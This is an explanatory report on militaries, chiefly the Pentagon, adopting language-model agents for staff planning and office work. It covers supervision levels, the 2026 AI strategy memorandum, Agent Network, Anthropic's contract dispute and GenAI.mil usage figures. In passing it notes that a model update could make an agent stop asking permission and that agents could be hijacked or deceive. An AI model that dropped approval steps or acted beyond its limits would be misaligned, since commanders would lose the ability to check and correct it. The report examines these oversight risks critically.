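# Frontier language models as lightly supervised agents in military command and administration

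## Military AI agents, command staffs and human oversight

Armed forces have begun to use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for work that staff officers and clerks used to do. This work includes searching intelligence reports, drafting plans, tracking supplies and filling in forms. The newest systems are AI agents, which take a goal from a person and then choose their own intermediate steps, such as which databases to search and which possibilities to drop. In June 2026 the Pentagon (the US defence department, which its own 2026 documents call the Department of War) launched one such project, Agent Network, to give commanders options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that several other militaries are building comparable systems or may soon do so.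 Every such project raises the question of how much of the work a person still checks, and how much that person can know about the steps behind it.

Supporters of the change start from the size of modern headquarters. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) says that Napoleon would recognise the structure of today's staffs, which have grown to cope with air, space and information warfare until extra people bring diminishing returns. The article grew out of work at CSIS, a Washington think tank that also produced a fuller version of the case, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. In that report, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that AI compresses decisions from days to minutes and that smaller staffs working with it produce better options faster, as long as officers can verify the recommendations and take over if networks fail. The Pentagon's AI office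 funded the report and Strohmeyer works for the company Scale AI, so it is best read as well-informed advocacy.

### How an agent works

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two developers' definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's depends on whether the model directs its own processes and tool use. Two offices can therefore both announce "agents" when one has bought a chatbot with a search function and the other a program that plans for hours. Here, "agent" means a language model connected to tools, memory and a control loop so that it can pursue a goal over many steps.

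The model, often a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available), interprets the situation and selects the next action. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a database query, a map service or a connected sensor. Memory holds notes from the current session and any carried over from earlier ones. The control loop gives the model the goal, the list of tools and the contents of memory, and the model writes out an action, such as a query for fuel stocks at a depot. Ordinary software runs the query and returns the result to the model, which selects another action. The cycle repeats until the model determines that the goal is met or stops to request human input.

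For a large goal, an orchestrator breaks the work into tasks and assigns them to agents, tools or vehicles. Some of those agents may be sub-agents, each running its own loop and returning a result for the orchestrator to merge. The trajectory is the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and intermediate results. Because each output becomes the next input, a small early difference can affect every later step. Richard and colleagues point out that two staffs could give the same planning agent an identical problem and get different options, even if neither staff made an error.

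A chatbot stops after one reply and leaves the person to carry the result to the next step. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, tried Microsoft's Copilot on military material and found that it summarised a handbook and a mission report well. They concluded that, for logistics, a language model would need to be connected to other tools before it could do more than handle text. The model they used is long out of date, but the connection to other tools that they described is close to what an agent adds.

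Language-model agents differ more sharply from older targeting and data-fusion software. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), Davidovic describes the older software as a fixed pipeline. Engineers decided in advance what should trigger an alert, such as an object crossing a perimeter, and a commander could not tell the system mid-operation that the priority was now a hostage in one of several trucks. A language-model agent could act on that instruction by choosing which cameras to consult and weighing what they show. It could also infer that a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera track of 38 mph probably belong to the same vehicle, whereas older software would need a hand-written rule to match them.

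That flexibility moves some decisions from the code to the running model, including when the evidence is good enough and when to consult a person. Even if the designers write an explicit rule for consulting someone, the model still has to judge whether the rule applies. Davidovic argues from this that such agents displace human judgment. The examples are hypothetical. Davidovic uses Lattice, a command product from the defence company Anduril, as a comparison throughout, and says there is no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its core.

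### Agents and AI pilots

Unlike a staff agent, which reads intelligence reports, an AI pilot flies an aircraft. It is usually a specialised control system that learned by trial and error in simulators. It turns speed, position and sensor readings into control movements many times a second.

An orchestrator can connect language-model agents with autonomous vehicles. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, offered a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language, by stating the effects they want and the constraints, timing and priorities. Davidovic thinks language-model agents are the obvious way to do this and maybe the only one. The agent would turn a plain-language order into tasks, which the flight software on each vehicle would carry out. The agent may decide which aircraft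 goes where, even though it doesn't fly them.

### What a headquarters does

Command and control is the exercise of a commander's authority over assigned forces. Richard and colleagues distinguish command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which adjusts those conditions as events unfold. An agent that reorders priorities between units when new information comes in is therefore exercising control, even if nobody decided that it should. Choosing which sources to query has a similar effect, because it determines what information the commander will have.

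In a headquarters, staff officers share this work. The US Army's method is the military decision-making process, which Kuczynski (2023) describes in *Military Decision-Making Process* as a way to set the conditions for commanders to make effective decisions. The staff first analyses the mission, including what higher command wants, what the enemy is doing, and what forces and supplies are available. It then develops detailed options for carrying out the mission, called courses of action, and tests them in a wargame. The commander approves one and the staff turns it into orders. A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned says the staff members who advise the commander should also "aggressively seek information" in their own fields throughout the process and apply it to their recommendations.

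*Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) shows how this works in a division, a formation of many thousands of soldiers. One cell controls the current fight, a second prepares the next one, and a plans cell works on what comes after that. The second cell has five authorised posts and the plans cell nine, in a headquarters that can have more than 580. Plans become more detailed as their execution approaches. The plans cell produces a day-by-day schedule, which the second cell refines into blocks of two or four hours. The planners receive reports from the current fight through a regular assessment meeting, and the headquarters sends changes to the brigades in short daily orders.

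Human staffs do not always test plans or hand them over well, which matters in any comparison with software. In the exercises Harrell describes, plans often went from first concept to targeting without a wargame, and handovers often consisted of dropping files in a folder. Harrell still wants a face-to-face briefing between cells, because people new to a plan ask questions that the original planners have stopped asking.

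An agent can remove the check that conversation between officers provides, without anyone noticing. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, three sub-agents separately model supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each returns a sound answer, but the answers assume different timelines. The orchestrator merges them without the conversation in which one officer would have told another, "that's not when we move".

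Militaries also do a great deal of office work, which the Pentagon calls "business". Govinfo's text of *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the body of US law on the military, lists business systems as those for finance, contracting, logistics, planning and budgeting, installations, human resources, and training and readiness. It excludes national security systems, which include those used for command and control. The work is harder to separate than the legal categories suggest, because a stock count in a depot's accounts is business data but becomes operational information once a planner relies on it to send a convoy.

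### Four levels of supervision

Engineers have graded automation for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea vehicles remotely. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They separate an agent's autonomy from its ability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action. An agent's designers and owners therefore choose how closely people supervise it, and they can choose differently for the same software.

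For staff work, four arrangements cover most of the ground:

- **Approval of every action.** The agent proposes each step and waits for a person.
- **Approval of the final product.** The agent works alone, and a person accepts, changes or rejects the result before anyone acts on it.
- **Monitoring with power to stop.** The agent acts as it goes while a person watches and can interrupt.
- **Standing authority within limits.** A person sets goals and boundaries in advance, and the agent acts inside them and reports.

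Under minimal oversight, people set goals and limits but do not review most of the individual steps. The term covers all of these except approval of every action, and it includes cases where an officer signs the final plan. Software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides is called a decision-support system, regardless of how many of the earlier steps anyone saw.

Civilian use suggests how supervision may change as users gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on records from Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic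 interprets this as a move from approving steps to active monitoring. That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code to check that it works, but an officer reviewing a plan cannot test it that way until it is carried out.

People can also trust the software too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, which lets errors through. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment, which wastes good work. A headquarters may well suffer from both at once, in different officers or on different tasks. Approval rates are a poor guide to either problem. Richard and colleagues observe that these rates rise when a system becomes more reliable and also when approving becomes routine, so a rate close to 100% could reflect an excellent system or an inattentive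 officer. They recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it.

### One request at four levels

Suppose an infantry company is cut off on the far bank of a river with two days of water left, and the commander asks an AI agent for three options to resupply it. The agent can access stock records, weather forecasts, aircraft schedules and engineers' reports. It sets up three sub-agents, for supplies, routes and transport. Early on, the routes sub-agent finds a report that the only usable ford is mined, and it drops every plan that crosses there. A newer report that engineers have cleared the ford is in another database, which the sub-agent never searches.

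When an officer must approve every action, the agent chooses only what to propose next. The officer sees each query before it runs and each result as it arrives, including the report about the mines. An officer who knows the mines have been cleared can correct the agent, and one who does not can at least ask how old the report is. However, the officer reviews only the steps the agent proposes, and so gets no prompt about a database the agent does not propose to search. Approval is also slow. Three sub-agents can submit requests faster than anyone can read them, and an officer with other duties will start approving them unread. In Anthropic's data from outside customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The company's first explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

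When an officer approves only the final product, the agent does all the searching, comparing and discarding alone. The officer sees three finished options: a night helicopter drop, a relay of cargo drones and an armoured convoy by a longer road, each with timings and risks. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* sets out five tests that US Marine Corps planners apply to a course of action, which should be feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable from the others and complete. The officer can see from the page whether the three options differ and whether they cover the task. Feasibility and acceptability are harder to judge. Feasibility depends on stock counts and road reports that the agent selected, and whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on what else was possible, including options the agent discarded.

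The document does not mention the ford. The officer makes a real choice among the remaining plans, but had no part in selecting the sources or ruling out the crossing. A list of references would help the officer check what the agent read, but not find what it missed. If memory then stores "ford mined" as a plain fact, the next shift inherits it. Richard and colleagues describe this hazard in a scenario about a shared maritime picture, where a system gives the relieving officer its own inferences along with the observations, without marking which is which.

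**Monitoring with power to stop.** Now the agent starts preparations while it is still drafting. It reserves two helicopters, asks a drone unit to scout a landing site and tells the depot to start packing. The officer sees a running log or a map and can halt the agent, but it acts without waiting for permission. If the reservation takes aircraft away from casualty evacuation, the officer can cancel it, but has to notice the entry before the crews have moved. The log may not show discarded plans, and if it does, the decision about the ford is easy to miss among the other entries. In a busier battle, the agent does more and the officer has less time to stop any of it.

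**Standing authority within limits.** The commander made the decision days earlier, in a set of instructions: keep every forward unit above one day's water, use no more than four cargo drones a night, commit no crewed aircraft and stay out of the neighbouring unit's area. The agent may spot a water shortage before anyone asks about it. It compares the options itself, sends the drones and reports to the officer afterwards, so by the time the commander asks for options, it has already begun carrying one out. If no plan fits the limits, it asks the officer for permission.

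Human judgment still applies here through the commander's limits, but the commander wrote them before anyone knew about the river. A simple counter outside the model can enforce a limit of four drones, but an instruction to favour "urgent" cases leaves the model to decide what urgent means.

Evidence on how military AI agents and their human oversight work in practice comes from official orders and contracts, records of everyday use, the 2026 war with Iran, experiments with officers, simulations in which models make the decisions, and tests of agents on long tasks. Research on testing methods, along with legal and ethical writing, addresses what conclusions those results support and who is responsible when an agent's work goes wrong.

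## What governments have ordered and bought

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent senior officials and commanders a six-page strategy for turning the US military into an "AI-first" force. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) is the closest thing to a public order to build military AI agents. In it Hegseth sets deadlines for named offices and defines what will count as success. Some of the initiatives appear only in a classified annex.

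### The January 2026 memorandum

The strategy centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which Hegseth wants the rest of the department to copy.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster simulations that use AI |
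| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replacing static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Commercial AI models for three million civilian and military staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A method for building and deploying agents in office work |

Each project has a single leader and a sponsoring organisation. The leaders report progress monthly to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth gave them six months, until 9 July, to have future users demonstrate a first version. Every service, combatant command and defence agency also had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to advance in the same way.

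Two of the seven projects are named for agents, and Hegseth describes each in one sentence. Agent Network covers military operations. Enterprise Agents covers administration, and its product is a "playbook" for developing and deploying agents quickly and securely. Neither sentence specifies which tasks an agent may perform or which it must leave to a person.

The order on data may affect agents as much as either project does. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) can now direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses the office data has seven days to justify the refusal. Wider access makes it easier to avoid missing information, such as the unread report of the cleared ford in the river-crossing example, but it also exposes more data to a mistaken or hijacked agent.

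Hegseth tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how far a system pursues what its developers and users intend. If Hegseth means it in that sense, he accepts that some agents will pursue the wrong thing. But he does not define the word, and the surrounding lines are about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may partly have meant agreement between offices.

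Hegseth's argument depends on there being a race. If a rival's staff can plan in minutes, a slower American staff may lose chances it cannot get back. Jensen and Strohmeyer make a similar case. The argument is much weaker for office work, where an enemy gains nothing if an expense claim takes another month. Hegseth applies the same rule to planning and office work and offers no estimate of either risk.

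The CDAO must arrange with its suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion in future purchases. Models improve quickly, and an agent running on an old one will make mistakes that a newer one would avoid. But an update can also change an agent's behavior. One that reliably asked for permission could stop asking, and 30 days leaves little time to discover this. The public text does not require tests to be repeated after an update.

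Hegseth also tells programme managers to buy modular systems, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. This protects the Pentagon from depending on a single supplier. However, the model, the orchestrator and the tools may then come from different companies, none of which has necessarily tested the whole system.

A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring and authorisations to operate, which are the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. Much of the Pentagon's guidance on testing and responsible AI is internal policy, and the public text exempts none of it from waiver. Hegseth separately orders the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum.

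Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up this board and receives the monthly progress reports. He also supervises the CDAO, which the Pentagon moved into his office in 2025. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a reorganisation in January replaced three overlapping oversight bodies with one "Action Group", which Michael also leads. Some analysts had warned that moving the CDAO would bury its work, but its acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, said in an interview for Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let the office move much more quickly. That seems likely, and giving Michael all these roles means Congress has one person to question. It also puts the official responsible for fielding agents quickly in charge of the body that decides which internal checks they can skip.

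The CDAO must measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and mission effect. The Pentagon's cost-assessment director will also review the resources of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI. Commands therefore have a financial reason to use agents widely, but no similar reason to record how often agents are wrong, or how often and why officers reject their advice. Richard and colleagues recommend keeping such a record.

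The public text also contains no instruction on how closely people should supervise an agent. A command could comply either by requiring approval of every action or by giving an agent standing authority within limits.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network in June 2026, shortly before the six-month deadline. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the CDAO leads the project with the three combatant commands that run US forces in the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The release names two companies, Palantir and Lumbra. Palantir supplies the command software behind the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence. Lumbra, a newer firm led by military and intelligence veterans, supplies orchestration software that already runs on US government systems.

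The release credits "frontier AI companies" in general but does not name the language model that the agents run on. The large developers publish test results for their models, including results on deception and on disobeying instructions, but outsiders assessing this system cannot look up the relevant results without knowing which model it uses.

The agents "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". In the river-crossing example, the agent answered a commander's question. An agent that scans continuously must also judge which developments deserve a commander's attention. If it wrongly dismisses a convoy as routine, the commander sees no answer that might reveal the mistake. An officer could still notice the convoy, but only if the headquarters keeps people looking.

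The Pentagon says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Hegseth's memorandum describes the same project as covering work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps in an attack, which US forces usually list as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The word "execution" suggests that agents would help carry out those steps.

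The two statements can both be true. Hegseth's phrase describes "decision support", so he may mean that agents help people at every stage while a person orders each attack. An agent could then do most of the work in the chain without breaking the promise. It could find an object, identify it, follow it, propose a weapon and assess the damage, as long as a person ordered the strike.

The meaning of "select" is less clear. Suppose agents examine 500 vehicles and present five to a commander, who approves two. The commander selected those two in the sense that nothing would have happened to them without approval, but the agents had already selected the five that the commander would consider. The release does not define the term, but its description of agents producing options only makes sense if narrowing the list does not count as selecting. If so, the promise guarantees that a human makes the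 final decision, but leaves open how much of the earlier judgment is human.

The memorandum also has more force than the release. It is an order to the department, while the release describes a product and creates no rule that would stop the Pentagon from changing it. The promise also covers only this project, and not, for example, Swarm Forge or the agents that other commands may build as they follow the Pentagon's lead.

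It is also unclear how much of Agent Network existed at its launch. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, called it "warfighting AI at operational scale". On its website, the CDAO described a phased approach that starts with a framework for agents and puts "initial targeting agents" into use within the first year. The website's description is more specific, so it is probably the better guide. If so, some of the capabilities in the release were still plans in June. The release also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but describes no tests already carried out. Tucker's (2026) report on the launch, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

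### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was buying from the frontier laboratories before Hegseth wrote his strategy. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In mid-2025 the CDAO also made awards of up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI and xAI, and listed developing AI agents as one of their purposes.

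In his January memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. AI companies normally publish rules on what customers may do with their models, but under the new clause a company could no longer prohibit any lawful use by the Pentagon.

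Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involvement. He objected to them mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable, and he did not rule out such weapons in future. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. He argued that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Requiring surveillance to be lawful is therefore a weak limit if the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible.

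By Amodei's account, the Pentagon threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and to declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label never before applied to an American firm. It also threatened to force the company to remove the safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic* that emails between Amodei and Michael, which a court later released, support the view that the dispute was about guardrails and not access to the models.

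The Pentagon also has a serious argument. Elected governments are supposed to decide how armed forces operate, and a commander cannot easily plan around software if its supplier can veto some uses. Amodei accepted part of this. He wrote that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The two sides disagreed over whether a supplier may rule out whole categories of use in advance.

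Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have prohibited a staff agent. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude, and Agent Network, as the Pentagon describes it, falls outside his definition of an autonomous weapon. But the clause removes the supplier's terms as a possible source of limits on staff agents. The remaining sources are the law, the Pentagon's own policies and whatever the model's training leads it to refuse. The Barrier Removal Board can waive some of those policies. Amodei understood the Pentagon to want safeguards removed as well as contract terms changed, which would also weaken the limits that come from training.

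On 27 February the government carried out two of its threats. President Trump announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The Pentagon and OpenAI reached a deal within hours. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law behind the designation was narrow, covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The war with Iran had begun days earlier, and he also offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during a transition so that forces would not lose their tools "in the middle of major combat operations".

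Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ordered the Pentagon to withdraw one designation. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). She also held that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic in breach of the First Amendment and had denied it a proper process beforehand, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). A week later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signalled that relations were improving, as reported in *Anthropic Back in Trump's Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

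In the second case, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national-security risk covered by law. This designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which allows urgent exclusions on security grounds.

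On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take it up, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had won against one designation and lost against the other. The judges in both cases considered whether the Pentagon had lawfully used its powers against a company that tried to restrict military uses of AI, and neither ruling settles whether suppliers should be able to impose such restrictions.

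### Plain-language orders for drones

In the same month as Hegseth's memorandum, the Defense Innovation Unit opened a prize for plain-language orchestrator software, which would bring agents closer to the fighting. An officer might write, "Watch the bridge until dawn and stay south of the river." The software would have to choose the aircraft, plan their fuel and relief, and decide what to do if fog hid the bridge from the south bank, which an officer writing a one-sentence order is unlikely to have considered. The promise about targets made for Agent Network does not cover this software. The prize shows that the Pentagon wants to buy such software, but it is still some way from having it in service.

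Hegseth has also proposed a new headquarters for such vehicles, Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September 2026. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) draws on a copy of the planning team's memo of 30 November. The team aims to send the president its choice for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not pass legislation.

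The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. It does not mention language models or staff agents, but a headquarters with thousands of drones cannot assign a person to plan each flight, so it will need some kind of orchestration software. The team's memo leaves open how much that software may decide alone.

### Other militaries

China's programme is harder to follow because most of the public evidence is research papers. In 2024 researchers, some of them at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a model for answering military questions that they had built on an early version of Meta's freely available Llama. They named command decision-making as a possible later use. In 2025 a team at Xi'an Technological University said that its system, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield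 scenarios in 48 seconds, which it estimated would have taken human planners 48 hours. In both cases the developers were describing their own prototypes, and the speed of the Xi'an system is little evidence of the quality of its assessments. The accounts show that Chinese researchers want to use language models for the same staff work as the Pentagon does, but not that any Chinese headquarters relies on such a system.

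Britain and NATO have so far publicly committed to the networks on which agents could run. The UK's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons, and the government promised £1 billion towards it. NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in March 2025 for the command that runs its operations, only six months after setting out its requirements. Neither commitment hands staff work to an agent, but a headquarters that has done the slow, expensive work of connecting its data can add agents later with much less effort and public notice.

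### What the public record leaves out

Orders and press releases are good evidence of what leaders want and have told others to do, but poor evidence of which systems are in use. An outsider cannot learn from them how many agents Agent Network uses, which databases those agents can search, what they can do without approval or how often commanders reject the options they propose. Even a true statement that a person makes every decision leaves out how much time that person had and what information they could see.

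Less information is also publicly available than before. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reproduces the substance of the release. The change follows an executive order of 29 September that directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". As Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) notes, the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one, so the new name doesn't reflect a technical advance. Programmes and contracts continue as before.

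After the CDAO was renamed, its website changed more than its programmes did. The old site listed nine senior officials, including the director of the Maven programme and the deputy responsible for warfighting. In late November, Vincent found that the new site listed two (*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). Pentagon spokespeople would not tell her who runs Maven. An anonymous source told her that the previous director had left that post and that several other senior positions were empty.

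Staffing is one of the few ways outsiders can check promises of oversight. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the central Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That was the month after Hegseth told every part of the department to speed up. Individual commands may have their own reviewers, so the figure does not prove that nobody is checking the agents.

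## Agents in offices, staff paperwork and network defence

Most of the Pentagon's AI users work in ordinary offices. On 9 December 2025 they logged in to find a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI", with a link to GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models for everyday work. A senior official in one Army office recalled in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* that people there wondered whether someone had hacked their computers, but the link was genuine. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that Hegseth told all staff in a memorandum of the same date to learn the platform and build it into their daily work immediately.

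The Pentagon's generative AI portal opened with only Google's Gemini models. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026. Officials had planned to add Claude too, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon had announced the ChatGPT partnership more than six months earlier, in February. The approval followed months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, so Hegseth's push for speed evidently did not remove every check. But security tests mainly establish whether a system protects the data people put into it, so a model can pass them and still get a figure wrong.

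### What the usage figures count

GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months. On 22 September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million of the department's three million people had used it and about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a larger number from the Pentagon's top AI officer.

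The two figures cannot both be current, because a site cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had. Mazol's was probably old, because *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost the same total at the start of July, before ChatGPT and Grok arrived. The two officials may also have counted users differently.

Other claims don't distinguish between trying the site and relying on it. In June Emil Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Defense One's Google-sponsored page *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage* likewise calls the 1.7 million "daily users", though Mazol estimated that fewer than a third of them used the site daily.

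These figures cover everyone who uses the site, including people who only chat with a model. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) has the best count of agents, which comes from an anonymous official. By mid-April, less than five weeks after the agent-building tool appeared, staff had built over 103,000 agents and run them in 1.1 million sessions (a session is one use of one agent by one person).

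The official put current use at about 180,000 sessions a week. GenAI.mil then had about 1.2 million users, so at most 15% of them could have run an agent in a typical week, and fewer if some people ran several sessions. Weekly use was also below the average of at least 220,000 sessions since the launch. Some of the early sessions were probably run by people trying out a new tool.

Later totals are larger and harder to interpret. At the start of May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* mentioned "hundreds of thousands of agents", and Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, another Google-sponsored page, puts the number above half a million. Neither source gives a count of sessions, and someone who makes four versions of an agent before one works adds four to the total.

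### Building an agent

On 10 March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, a tool that turns a user's plain-language description of a task into an agent, with no programming by the user. The supplier's examples, given by Kelly (2026) in *Gemini for Government*, include drafting papers for a meeting, writing award nominations and breaking a large goal into a checklist. The War Department goes further in its own notice, *Launch of Agent Designer*, and says that agents can carry out several steps, draw on various data sources, write after-action reports and analyse financial data.

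Some of these are agents only in a loose sense. A program that turns notes into an award nomination is close to a chatbot with saved instructions. The public totals count such programs together with agents that choose their own steps. The simpler programs may well make up most of the total, because they are easier to build.

GenAI.mil is authorised for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest grade for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Users can give a model their own files, and in June the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, began moving a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto the platform (CDAO, 2026). Gemini can also draw on the web. The CDAO said in its launch release that this "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented answers. A defence official told DefenseScoop that web access was "catastrophic for accuracy" in any context, because the platform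 pulled in stored web pages by default and most users would not know to turn this off.

The official's "any context" is too broad. Web search helps with questions about public facts, but it can do harm when the right answer is in a unit's own records, because the agent may use a plausible page from elsewhere instead.

The approval process focuses on the platform. The anonymous official told Breaking Defense that the Level 5 authorisation shows the system meets "rigorous security controls". Robert Malpass, a deputy head of the CDAO, also praised the office's testers for their work on safety and reliability. But neither official described a separate approval for each agent, and according to the launch notice, users can share agents with their teams "for immediate deployment". The remaining check is the person who runs the agent, who is supposed to review the draft before submitting it. In the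 terms used earlier, this person approves the final product, often without having built the agent.

Staff created agents without waiting for the playbook that Hegseth's Enterprise Agents project is supposed to produce. Well over 100,000 agents already existed in September, when Cameron Stanley of the CDAO said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating them. His main worry was a shortage of computing power, and he wanted models of the right size for each job. A small, cheap model may be fine for filling in a travel form but poor at estimating an operation's fuel needs, so someone will have to know which agents are doing which tasks.

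### Classified networks

When the Google agents launched, Michael said they would start on unclassified networks because most users were there. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026), he was already discussing classified use with Google. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, to put their AI on networks for secret and more restricted data. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear when the models would be deployed there. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that, of the original GenAI.mil partners, only Anthropic had models in use for classified work before then.

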